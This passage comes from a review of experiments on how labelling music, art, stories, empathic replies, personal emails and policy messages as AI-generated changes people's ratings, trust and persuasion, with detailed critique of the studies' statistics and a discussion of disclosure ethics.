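Averaging the ratings by song instead of by person hardly changed the figures for liking, but it lowered emotional intensity in the AI group by almost six points. Averaging the same ratings in a different order should not do that, so the researchers may have calculated intensity differently in the two analyses. A third analysis allowed for variation between both people and songs, and adjusted for listeners' traits. It estimated that emotional intensity was 3.5 points higher with the soundtrack label than with the AI label, with a confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 8.2 points higher. The experiment therefore did not establish an effect on emotion, but a moderate one remains possible.

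Stammer and colleagues argue that attitudes to AI, more than the label, explain the gap in liking. After they adjusted for attitudes and other traits, the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels was no longer significant, but it had only shrunk from 0.28 to 0.21 points (interval −0.02 to 0.43). Random assignment should have spread attitudes fairly evenly across the groups, so attitudes are an unlikely cause of the gap. The researchers also measured attitudes after the music, when the label might already have influenced them.

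People with a favourable view of AI rated the music higher in all three groups, including the one that believed it was hearing film music. The generator mattered more than the label. Listeners rated Suno's pieces 0.59 points above Stable Audio's, about twice the gap between the soundtrack and AI labels.

For a rule that requires AI labels, the closest comparison is between the AI group and the guessing group, whose liking for the music differed by 0.02 points. This suggests that a label would barely reduce how much people like AI music. But the estimate is imprecise. In the adjusted analysis, the guessing group could have liked the music anywhere from 0.27 points less to 0.20 points more than the AI group.

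The guessing group's suspicion may also have hidden a penalty for the AI label. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human), these listeners gave the songs 3.26 on average, slightly towards AI, so they already partly suspected AI without being told. An audience that assumes human authorship would start closer to the soundtrack group, and an AI label could lower its liking ratings by nearer 0.28 points. Even that figure may be too high, because people tend to think well of film music, which may have raised the soundtrack group's ratings. The effect of a disclosure rule on liking therefore depends on what people assume when there is no label, and it should shrink if they come to expect AI music.

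A label may affect people's choices about music more than their experience of it. Participants in these experiments had to listen whatever the label, whereas a streaming customer can skip the song. According to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), people are less willing to pay for AI-generated music, and musicians' royalties could shrink if listeners encountered only labelled AI tracks. In a 2026 study by Edelblum and Poe, which He and Sun summarise, people's stated resistance to AI songs weakened after they heard them, but some remained reluctant to endorse the music.

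## Experiments that change only the label on pictures and creative writing

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) pooled the results of label experiments that measured how people respond to visual art when they know that AI was used to make it. De Rooij sorted the measurements into three kinds of response and found a statistically significant drop in each.

| Kind of response | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled effect |
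|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Colour, brightness, shape | 6 | 16 | Small drop |
| Emotion and valuation | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small drop |
| Knowledge and meaning | Profundity, creativity, skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate drop |

As with music, the AI label seems to lower considered judgements most. But the middle category combines feelings such as awe with verdicts such as liking and beauty, so its pooled figure cannot isolate the drop in feeling. According to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), some comparisons set the AI label against a human label and others against no label, so the pooled drops may overstate the effect of adding an AI label to an unlabelled picture.

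The sensory result is the most surprising, because a label cannot make a picture less bright. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* suggests how it might arise, with an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 randomly labelled images on eight qualities, including brightness, colour, skill and likely price. The AI label lowered all eight ratings, by 0.18 points on average and by 0.45 points for price, which fell the most. The ratings were so closely related (an internal consistency of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum) that those for brightness may mostly reflect people's general opinion of the picture. Someone who is disappointed to learn that AI made an image may mark it down on everything without seeing duller colours. Asking people to adjust a grey patch until it matched the picture's brightness would better test whether the label changes what they see.

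The *d* in that experiment was 0.51, but this isn't comparable with the similar figure for Agudo's piano piece, because the 0.51 is based on the spread of the differences between each person's two averages.

### Who minds, and where

The penalty for AI art was larger among older people, and larger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. For pictures of recognisable things, the penalty was smaller on meaning but larger on emotional response than it was for abstract art. Chance and these factors did not explain all the variation in the results, and de Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

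De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI art may fade, as resistance to photography did after the nineteenth century. The age difference fits that prediction, but it would also appear if people became less tolerant of new techniques as they aged. Age and setting may also be hard to separate, because laboratories often recruit students. De Rooij has funding to repeat the work in galleries and museums, and expected the first results in late 2026.

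The penalty does appear among young people in a laboratory. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, showed pairs of paintings to 65 people with an average age of 24, labelling one painting in each pair as human and the other as AI. An image generator had made all the paintings, and in an earlier test people could not reliably tell them from human paintings shown beside them. Participants liked a painting less when it was labelled as AI.

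In a second experiment, the penalty was much smaller for participants who had to remember a four-digit number while they looked at each painting. In a third, Wang and colleagues added a description of about 30 words, like a gallery caption, and the gap between the labels narrowed. They conclude that the label has little effect on a viewer's first impression and mostly interferes with the search for meaning that follows. This would explain why de Rooij found the largest drop in judgements of meaning. But people who are busy remembering a number may also pay less attention to the label, which would shrink its effect at any stage.

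De Rooij also objects that many of these experiments present AI as an artist working alone, whereas real artists usually treat it as a material they shape. The idea of an autonomous machine artist may raise fears of AI replacing people, and so provoke a stronger reaction than an honest description of the work would. If so, describing AI as a person's tool should reduce the penalty. Experiments on writing have tested this directly.

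### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 preregistered experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. The experiments had 27,491 participants in total, according to Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Each person read a poem or story and was told either that AI had written it or that a human had. Ratings averaged 6.2 per cent lower when the writing was attributed to AI, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. That would lower a story's rating from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

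The supposed human author was usually "a participant in a prior study", so a famous name did not inflate the difference. However, all the comparisons were with work labeled as human-made, not with unlabeled work.

In most of the experiments, the researchers tried to make the penalty grow, shrink or disappear. They varied the text, comparing first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge quality and coherence. They had people read articles about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities before the story, or gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. None of this changed the penalty reliably. Whether the writing was emotionally positive, negative or neutral also made no consistent difference, so the penalty does not seem to be specific to emotional writing.

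Raj and colleagues found two conditions that at first seemed to change the size of the penalty. In an experiment with 2,739 people, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but a follow-up with 3,510 people did not replicate this. In another experiment, with 864 people, giving the AI human traits made the penalty larger, but two repetitions with about 900 people each showed no such effect. If the researchers had stopped after either of the first results, they would have reported that a condition matters when it probably doesn't.

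The last three experiments bear on de Rooij's objection. In the largest, 1,572 people each read one of five prizewinning short stories, all by human writers. Readers who believed that AI had written the story rated its appeal 0.39 points lower than those who believed that a person had, and so did readers who believed that a person had written it using an AI model. Adding a human collaborator therefore did not help, but the description did not say what the person had contributed, and readers may have imagined someone typing a single request. People might respond more favorably to an artist who spends weeks reworking AI output.

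### Authenticity and reported emotion

Raj and colleagues also used mediation analysis to examine why ratings fell. They tested whether the AI attribution made a story seem less authentic, whether stories that seemed more authentic got higher ratings, and whether the attribution still predicted ratings after they accounted for authenticity. In every experiment that measured authenticity, the attribution no longer significantly predicted ratings after this adjustment. They therefore treat authenticity as the main explanation.

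This kind of analysis cannot establish cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the author labels but not the levels of authenticity. Readers may call a story inauthentic because they dislike it. Several other impressions passed the same test in at least some experiments, including the effort behind the story, how much readers liked the author, and whether the author seemed to understand human feelings. Readers may have had one general opinion that influenced all of these answers.

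Three of the experiments, with 9,002 people in total, asked readers about their emotional response. Attributing the story to AI lowered the reported response in all three. This is stronger evidence that labels reduce reported feeling than anything from the music experiments, whose samples rarely exceeded 400 people. However, it rests on a single question that readers answered alongside many others about the story's merits, so their general opinion of the story could have affected their answer.

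### A null result from a smaller sample

Todasco and Cesare's findings appear to contradict these results. Their participants read a very short story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from 2025, and enjoyed it about equally regardless of the listed author. The label did change how long they thought the story had taken to write.

| Author line | Enjoyment (1–7) | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|
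| Human | 5.08 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.81 | 75 minutes |
| AI | 4.88 | 6 minutes |

The times are geometric means, so a few guesses of several days do not dominate the average. Readers who saw no author line gave estimates much closer to those for the human author than to those for the AI, so most of them probably assumed a person had written the story.

Comparing the sizes of the effects largely resolves the contradiction. Raj and colleagues found an average drop of 6.2 per cent, and Todasco and Cesare found a drop of 0.2 points, or about 4 per cent. Todasco and Cesare had only 77 readers in one group and 83 in the other, so the true difference could plausibly lie between 0.24 points in the AI's favour and 0.64 points against it. If the true penalty were 6.2 per cent, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly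 370 readers per group. Even one of Raj and colleagues' own experiments, with 864 people, showed no significant drop in appeal when the AI had no human traits.

Todasco and Cesare say they could reliably detect only medium effects. Their data are consistent with a small penalty, no penalty or even a slight benefit. They also had to drop readers who could not identify the author line afterwards. These made up 27 per cent of those who saw one of the two stories under the human name, compared with 12 per cent in the other groups. Such uneven losses can make groups differ even though the researchers formed them at random.

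Other differences between the two projects could matter. Both recruited Americans through the same website, but Raj and colleagues finished collecting data about a year before Todasco and Cesare generated their stories, and attitudes may have changed in between. Todasco and Cesare described the AI as "specialized in creative writing", which is more flattering than just mentioning ChatGPT. Their stories were short and uplifting, whereas Raj and colleagues also used sadder material and longer fiction.

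The way researchers ask the question may matter too. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found a preference for human art when 102 people chose between two options, but did not reliably find one when 250 people gave ratings. Asking people to choose can reveal a preference too slight to show up on a seven-point scale. It can also make a slight preference look important, because someone who barely prefers one picture counts as much as someone who strongly prefers it.

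Readers who thought the story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, and the AI label cut the estimated time by more than nine-tenths. If believing in the author's effort caused enjoyment, the label should have reduced enjoyment noticeably, but it did not. In Todasco and Cesare's model, for one of the two stories, the loss of perceived effort lowered enjoyment by about one point out of seven, and something else about the label raised it by slightly more. A simpler explanation is that people who enjoy a story assume it took longer to write, in which case changing the estimate would have little effect on their enjoyment.

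Readers' own guesses about the author may affect their ratings as much as a label does. Chen and colleagues examined the poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, in which some readers were told who the author was and others had to guess. Among those who guessed, the difference in ratings between poems they took to be human and poems they took to be AI-written was about as large as the effect of telling the other readers. As in the picture quiz, though, how much readers enjoyed a poem may have shaped their guesses.

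### Ratings and willingness to pay

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers would also give up less money and time for a story they believed AI had written. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. The researchers then told half of them that ChatGPT had written the story and let the others believe Brown had.

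Abel and Johnson stopped the story halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending. They then drew a price at random. Anyone whose offer was at least that high paid the drawn price and read on. People had good reason to answer honestly, because a low offer could not reduce the price and could only make them miss the ending. The researchers also asked how many minutes of typing people would do to read the ending.

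| Measure | Brown | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator sounds authentic (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Deserves publication in a top literary journal (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Willing to pay for the ending | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Willing to work for the ending | 2.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Time spent reading the first part | 162 seconds | 158 seconds |

The ChatGPT group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, but the groups did not differ statistically significantly in payment, work or reading time. The 36.6 per cent of participants who said they would pay more for human writing rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they believed ChatGPT had written it, yet their willingness to pay hardly differed. Abel and Johnson conclude that bias against AI in people's assessments may not extend to their behaviour.

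The experiment was too small to establish this. Across all participants, offers were 4.8 cents higher for each standard deviation increase in assessment. On that basis, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by only about 1.3 cents. The measured difference was 0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents in either direction. The results are therefore consistent both with the label having no effect on offers and with it lowering them as much as the ratings would predict. They do make a drop of more than about 3 cents, or a sixth of the average offer, unlikely.

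In a similar test, Raj and colleagues asked people to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI attribution did not significantly change how many did so. But in this experiment, the one with 864 people, the plain AI attribution had not clearly lowered the story's appeal either, so the result does not show that ratings and payments diverge.

Reluctance may also be hard to detect halfway through a story, because people who have read that far often want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. A shopper who sees an AI label on a book's cover doesn't have that reason to read on. The choice was also private, whereas some people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

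The label did change how people read. Participants in the ChatGPT group were about eight percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would eventually use AI for his own writing. They were also less likely to remember who had said a particular line (80 per cent against 86). The difference in predictions may be due in large part to the story's subject, since a story about AI gives readers an unusual reason to think about whether AI wrote it.

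### Brain and eye responses to labelled faces

Ratings also can't show whether a label changes what people see or only what they say about it. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that this matters for disclosure because viewers who distrust a label can discount its effect on their opinion, but may never notice its effect on how they see the picture. To look for effects on perception, the researchers recorded brain activity and eye movements while 30 people viewed AI-generated faces and photographs of real ones. Each kind of face appeared with the label "Made with AI", with the label "Made by a human" and with no label, so some labels were false.

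Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage changes from large groups of brain cells. Averaging the signal over many trials reveals a series of peaks and dips after each image appears, and their timing gives clues about what the brain is doing. The researchers examined three of them:

- The N2, between 200 and 350 milliseconds, tends to grow when something is unexpected or relevant to the task.
- The P3, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, is linked to revising an interpretation.
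- The late positive potential, between 400 and 800 milliseconds, tends to be larger for images that matter to the viewer emotionally.

The true source of the face made no clear difference to any of the three. The N2 was somewhat larger for labeled faces than for unlabeled ones, by 0.19 microvolts when the label was true. The P3 was 0.17 microvolts larger for faces with false labels than for unlabeled faces. Mitrevska and colleagues interpret these differences to mean that viewers first notice the label, then reconsider the face if the two conflict. But the plausible ranges for both differences just include zero (−0.03 to 0.40 for the N2 and −0.02 to 0.36 for the P3), so this explanation is a hypothesis for a larger experiment to test.

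The P3 result also depends on how the researchers chose the faces. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 AI-generated faces, and the researchers kept the 82 that most clearly looked artificial. A "Made by a human" label on one of these faces was therefore false and also contradicted how the face looked. The brain can react to a false label only if something about the face suggests that the label is wrong, and AI faces that pass for real may not provide that cue.

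The eye movements changed more clearly. When an AI-generated face carried a label, viewers' eyes paused on the image about 4 per cent more often, and each pause was about 5 per cent shorter. With labelled real faces, the pauses were also shorter but hardly more frequent. This analysis compared faces with and without labels and did not separate "Made with AI" from "Made by a human", so it shows the effect of having any label, not of believing that AI made the face. Some of the extra pauses may have been on the label itself, which sat in a corner of the image. Viewers also had to judge after each face whether AI had made it, so unlike people scrolling through a social media feed, they had a reason to look for clues.

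The late positive potential matters most for emotional content, and neither the label nor the true source clearly changed it. Mitrevska and colleagues take this as a sign that labels affect how people evaluate a face without altering their emotional response. They also describe an earlier experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues (2023), which suggests that labels can alter that response. In that experiment, people saw real photographs and were told that some were AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was AI-generated, the usual early emotional response to it largely disappeared, while later activity linked to evaluation increased. Angry faces produced the same response whatever viewers believed.

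Mitrevska and colleagues suggest that the smiles account for the different results. If they are right, their experiment is weak evidence about emotional pictures, because a label can hardly weaken a response that the picture does not provoke. The contrast between smiles and angry faces also suggests that a label's effect depends on the emotion, perhaps because a smile may seem less warm when no real person is smiling, while an angry face can still look threatening.

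## Labels on emotional support and personal messages

A message of comfort, apology or condolence is evidence about the person who sent it. Someone can enjoy a sad song without supposing that the composer cares about them, but a grieving person who reads "I'm so sorry about your mother" usually takes it to mean that somebody thought about the loss and wanted to help. If AI wrote the message, the same words are weaker evidence of that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people may also value empathy because the giver has to give up time and attention for it, and a chatbot doesn't have to give up either.

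Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how labeling a message as AI-assisted changes what it reveals about its sender. In two studies, 399 people read scenarios about messages with and without the label. The label made the sender of an apology seem less warm, but it also made the sender of a message blaming someone seem less cold. In both cases, the label made the message weaker evidence of the sender's character, which hurts most when the message is meant to show that the sender cares.

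### Replies to people's own troubles

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on comfort, with nine studies of 6,282 people. In Study 1a, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another participant was writing it and told the others that AI was generating it.

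People who believed that a person had replied found the reply more empathic (*d* = 0.34) and reported a stronger sense of mutual warmth, energy and trust (*d* = 0.43). Across the nine studies, replies attributed to a human seemed more supportive and left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The pattern held for short and long replies, for different delays and for different AI models. Unlike the music and stories in the other experiments, the replies concerned the participants' own lives. The evidence consists of what people reported shortly after reading.

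The gap depended on the kind of empathy the replies emphasised. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (*cognitive* empathy), sharing the feeling (*affective* empathy) and caring enough to want to help (*motivational* empathy). *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that when the AI's replies emphasised understanding, people rated them almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them. When the replies emphasised shared feeling or care, people rated them higher if they thought a human had written them.

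Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project in December 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the replies. Zhao recruited 348 people and analysed data from 272. Most of those excluded had failed an attention check. The main result held, with a *d* of 0.47. This is larger than the original 0.34, but with a sample of this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the result doesn't show that the effect has grown.

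Zhao's write-up gives two sets of averages for perceived empathy. In the statistical output, the averages are 9.15 out of 10 for replies attributed to a human and 8.46 for those attributed to AI. In the text, they are 8.94 and 8.03. The figures in the output match the reported test. In both sets, the AI attribution lowered ratings, but people who thought they were reading AI still rated the reply above 8 on average.

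The effect seems weaker when people read support meant for someone else, possibly because they aren't being comforted themselves. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment (641 people), the authorship label had no significant effect. In the second (500 people), they repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of quality (*d* = 0.26) and of how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings (*d* = 0.21).

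The first experiment also included a group with no label. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. Human advice correctly labelled as human scored 3.64, so readers rated the AI advice higher even when both labels were accurate. That ranking may not hold for AI advice in general, because Festor and colleagues had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding.

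### Suspecting AI, and waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also asked people who thought a human had replied whether they believed AI had helped. The more they suspected it had, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or replies that felt stiff may have made them suspicious. Zhao found a link in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no link.

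If suspicion does the damage, secret AI use will eventually hurt people who write their own messages. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* warns that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume that AI wrote every message.

When Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one, 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply and the other 60 per cent chose the chatbot, according to the magazine Nautilus. The longest waits presumably reflect what people said they would accept, since an online experiment could not run for two years. Those who chose a human expected more understanding and care, and some hoped to feel less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

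Some people chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even if no reply came. They wanted a human reader, which better writing cannot provide. Their choice also helps explain what *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls a paradox in the research: people often rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, yet still prefer to get empathy from humans.

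### Messages from a named sender

Unlike a stranger's reply in an experiment, an email from a friend or a job applicant has a history behind it, and the reader will use the email to judge the sender. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) at the University of Michigan asked 647 American adults to each imagine receiving one email from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four emails.

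After reading the email, some participants learned how Alex had written it. All of them then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, diligence and intelligence. The table gives their average impression in standard deviations from the average for the whole experiment.

| What readers knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
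| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Readers' opinions of Alex the writer and Alex the AI user differed by a *d* of 1.69. A randomly chosen reader from the first group would have a better opinion of Alex than one from the second about 88 per cent of the time. This is far larger than any other label effect discussed so far, but readers were judging the sender, not the text. The case was also extreme, since Alex had not altered a word. One participant who imagined being thanked by a friend wrote of feeling hurt that Alex had been too lazy to do it personally.

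People who knew nothing about how Alex had written the email thought as well of Alex as those who knew that no AI was involved. Zhu and Molnar also estimated how suspicious people became once the researchers raised the possibility of AI. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

*I*(uncertain) = (1 − *p*) × *I*(human) + *p* × *I*(AI)

Here *I* is the average impression and *p* is the probability readers assign to AI authorship. Solving for *p* with the figures in the table gives about 19 per cent. The same reasoning suggests that readers who received no information put that probability at no more than about 6 per cent, even at the edge of the margin of error. Yet 46 per cent of the participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

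The 19 per cent may understate people's real suspicion. A reader who thinks Alex quite likely used AI may still give him or her the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled. Participants in the group without information may also have accepted the researchers' story that Alex had simply sent an email. Real recipients might look more closely, especially when they have money or a relationship at stake.

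Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later with another 654 people, bringing the total to just over 1,300. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that the new scenarios included an online dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. People who weren't told whether AI was used assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a known human writer. Frequent AI users were no more suspicious than others, although Molnar writes in The Conversation that they judged a known AI user slightly less harshly.

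These results help settle which baseline to use. It is unclear what listeners assume about unlabelled music, but readers seem to assume that a human wrote unlabelled personal messages. Adding an AI label to one should therefore count against the sender about as much as comparisons between AI-labelled and human-labelled messages suggest.

### Why senders stay silent

Senders who use AI usually lose no goodwill unless they admit it, in which case they lose a great deal. Molnar concludes in Dolan's article that heavy users can therefore seem more articulate without any penalty and have little reason to disclose their use. People who can't or won't use AI may look worse by comparison.

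The main reason for a selfish sender to disclose AI use is the risk of being found out. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that exposure erodes trust more than disclosure does. But even if a sender would lose twice as much goodwill through exposure as through disclosure, staying silent would lose less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Few readers suspect anything, so the chance is probably much lower than that for most personal messages.

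Gentler wording in a disclosure may reduce the damage but does not prevent it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had used AI to write it. These effects were smaller when AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

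Senders who write their own messages gain almost nothing by saying so if readers already assume it. The claim becomes worth making once readers have doubts, because Alex scored 0.39 when known to have written the message and 0.13 when the source was uncertain. But senders who used AI can make the same claim. A norm that depends on senders' honesty would therefore penalise those who admit using AI and give readers little reason to believe anyone else.

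### Disclosing how much AI wrote

Most people who use AI for a letter use it for only part of the work. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026, first released in October 2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues tested whether the amount of AI involvement affects how readers see the author. Their 261 Japanese participants read texts of about 20 sentences each and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. AI had actually written all of the texts, and humans had only tidied them up.

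In the 990 pairs of ratings, higher percentages did more damage to the author's perceived trustworthiness, care, competence and likability, and to readers' wish for further contact. The effect also depended on the kind of writing. The personal texts were an email to an old friend, a letter of thanks and a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. On a seven-point scale, disclosure lowered ratings of care and likability by about half a point more per question for these texts than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry. It lowered trustworthiness ratings by about a third of a point more, and competence ratings by less. Readers seem to have accepted that a letter-writer who used AI was capable while doubting that they cared.

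One reader, told that AI had contributed 10 per cent of an apology letter, wrote that even a little AI raised doubts about the letter's sincerity. The ratings cannot show whether most readers react this strongly to so little AI. The researchers fitted straight lines to the percentages, which would hide a sudden drop at the first 10 per cent, and they had only five ratings of each text at each level. Their results for personal writing also exclude the apology, because they grouped it with a political speech and a comment on a news article as attempts to convince.

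The ratings before disclosure approximate a no-label baseline, so the design is useful for judging a disclosure rule. But asking people the same questions before and after disclosure encourages them to change their answers. The design also resembles finding out about AI use later more than seeing a label at the start. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. The most common explanation in the written comments was that the use of AI seemed appropriate or merely assistive, and two-thirds of those comments came from readers told that AI's share was below half.

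### When the truth makes comfort weaker

A bereaved person might write to an online support service, receive a kind reply and feel less alone because they think a volunteer wrote it. If AI wrote it, saying so would probably take away some of the comfort. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that human flourishing could increase if AI helped more people feel heard and cared for, whether or not AI is capable of real empathy. This argument does not require secrecy, but it gives the service a reason not to disclose AI authorship when disclosure would leave the person worse off.

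Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares empathic AI to a placebo. A patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill, but a doctor who passes it off as a drug takes a decision away from the patient. The grieving person also has decisions to make, such as how much to confide, whether to write again and whether to look for company elsewhere. Many people in Rubin's study would rather have waited for a human, and people can't act on that preference if they think a human is already replying. Those who only wanted a person to read their story would not get that. Learning later that an AI wrote the reply could also undo the comfort and make them less willing to trust the next one.

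There is also a practical argument for disclosure, since a person who believes a volunteer is reading their messages may assume that someone will notice if they are in danger. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) argues that a system can acknowledge distress without posing as a clinician with feelings, and that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice calls for clinical judgement.

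The counterargument is that these reasons apply only to people who have alternatives. At two in the morning there may be no volunteer, and weaker comfort could matter a great deal to someone in acute distress. The experiments provide little evidence about such people because their participants were ordinary volunteers recruited online. But the evidence suggests that disclosure reduces comfort less than the dilemma implies. Zhao's participants still rated replies attributed to AI above 8 out of 10. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both had accurate labels. It also cites research in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

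Less encouragingly, PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which human therapy transcripts scored much higher than AI ones once readers knew which was which. But for someone with no human to turn to, the relevant comparison is between disclosed AI support and no support. The argument for secrecy also assumes that the support helps people, which is doubtful for companion chatbots that exploit users' feelings to keep them talking.

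A service could give a general notice that replies may come from a person or from AI, without saying which. In the Michigan experiment, telling people that a message might be from AI did only about a fifth as much damage as telling them it was. Such a notice might preserve most of the comfort, but people who want a human reader still could not tell whether they have one. A clear statement when someone first signs up would serve them better, and it would not interrupt a conversation during a crisis.

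A friend who uses AI to write a condolence letter may still care, even if the wording isn't their own. The Conversation's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* argues that people should disclose AI use in all but trivial cases, so that others can form accurate beliefs about the thoughts and feelings behind a message. It accepts that staying silent is sometimes permissible, though still deceptive, when other reasons outweigh the wrong. But a label that says only that AI was used can also mislead. A friend who spent an hour with a chatbot looking for the right words would get the same label as one who pasted in the first result, and the bereaved reader might wrongly conclude that neither cared. Nakano and colleagues recommend explaining what the AI was used for. "I wrote this myself and used AI to fix my English" gives the reader a fairer picture than a percentage would,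 though the reader may still trust the sender less.

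## Labels on persuasive messages and stories

Experiments on factual policy messages have found no sign that AI labels make them less persuasive. An argument for paying college athletes depends less on its author's feelings than a condolence letter does, since the letter is supposed to show that its sender cares. Readers can dislike learning that AI wrote the argument and still find its evidence convincing. Labels seem to weaken the effect of stories on beliefs, though the evidence for this is thinner. Warnings that a video is fake reduce its influence without removing it.

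### Four policies and three labels

The main experiment on written arguments is in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues. The paper appeared in February 2026 and uses data from July 2024. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write four messages of about 100 words each. One argued that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is too risky to consider. The others opposed importing drugs, supported salaries for college athletes, and supported making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. Each message had to cite two expert sources of data and quote an expert, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

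Each of the 1,601 American participants rated their agreement with one of these positions before and after reading the message. Before reading, they picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose which "expert AI model", "policy expert" or unattributed message they would get. Everyone assigned to the same topic then read the same text.

| Label | Shift towards the message (points out of 100) | Perceived accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
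|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

The average shift was 9.74 points, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

Most people apparently believed the labels. Gallegos and colleagues put the share at 92.0 per cent in the published paper. The abstract of their earlier preprint gave 94.6 per cent for both labelled groups, but that figure was for the AI label alone, and the figure for the human label was 89.3 per cent. All these figures are generous, because the researchers also counted people who had not wondered about the author until the survey asked, and some of them may have paid the label little attention.

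When asked who had written the message, 39 per cent of readers who saw no label said a human, 31 per cent said AI and the rest were unsure. The question itself may have made some of them suspicious. Even so, readers seem much less likely to assume a human author for an anonymous policy message than for an email from a friend, so an AI label has less of an assumption to correct.

### What the policy experiment could have missed

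After adjusting for the topic and people's initial views, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the shift by 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 1.73 points to an increase of 1.96. The label therefore probably didn't halve the messages' influence, but it could still have reduced it by 1.73 points, or about 18 per cent of the average shift. A reduction of that size might matter in a close election if a campaign reached millions of people.

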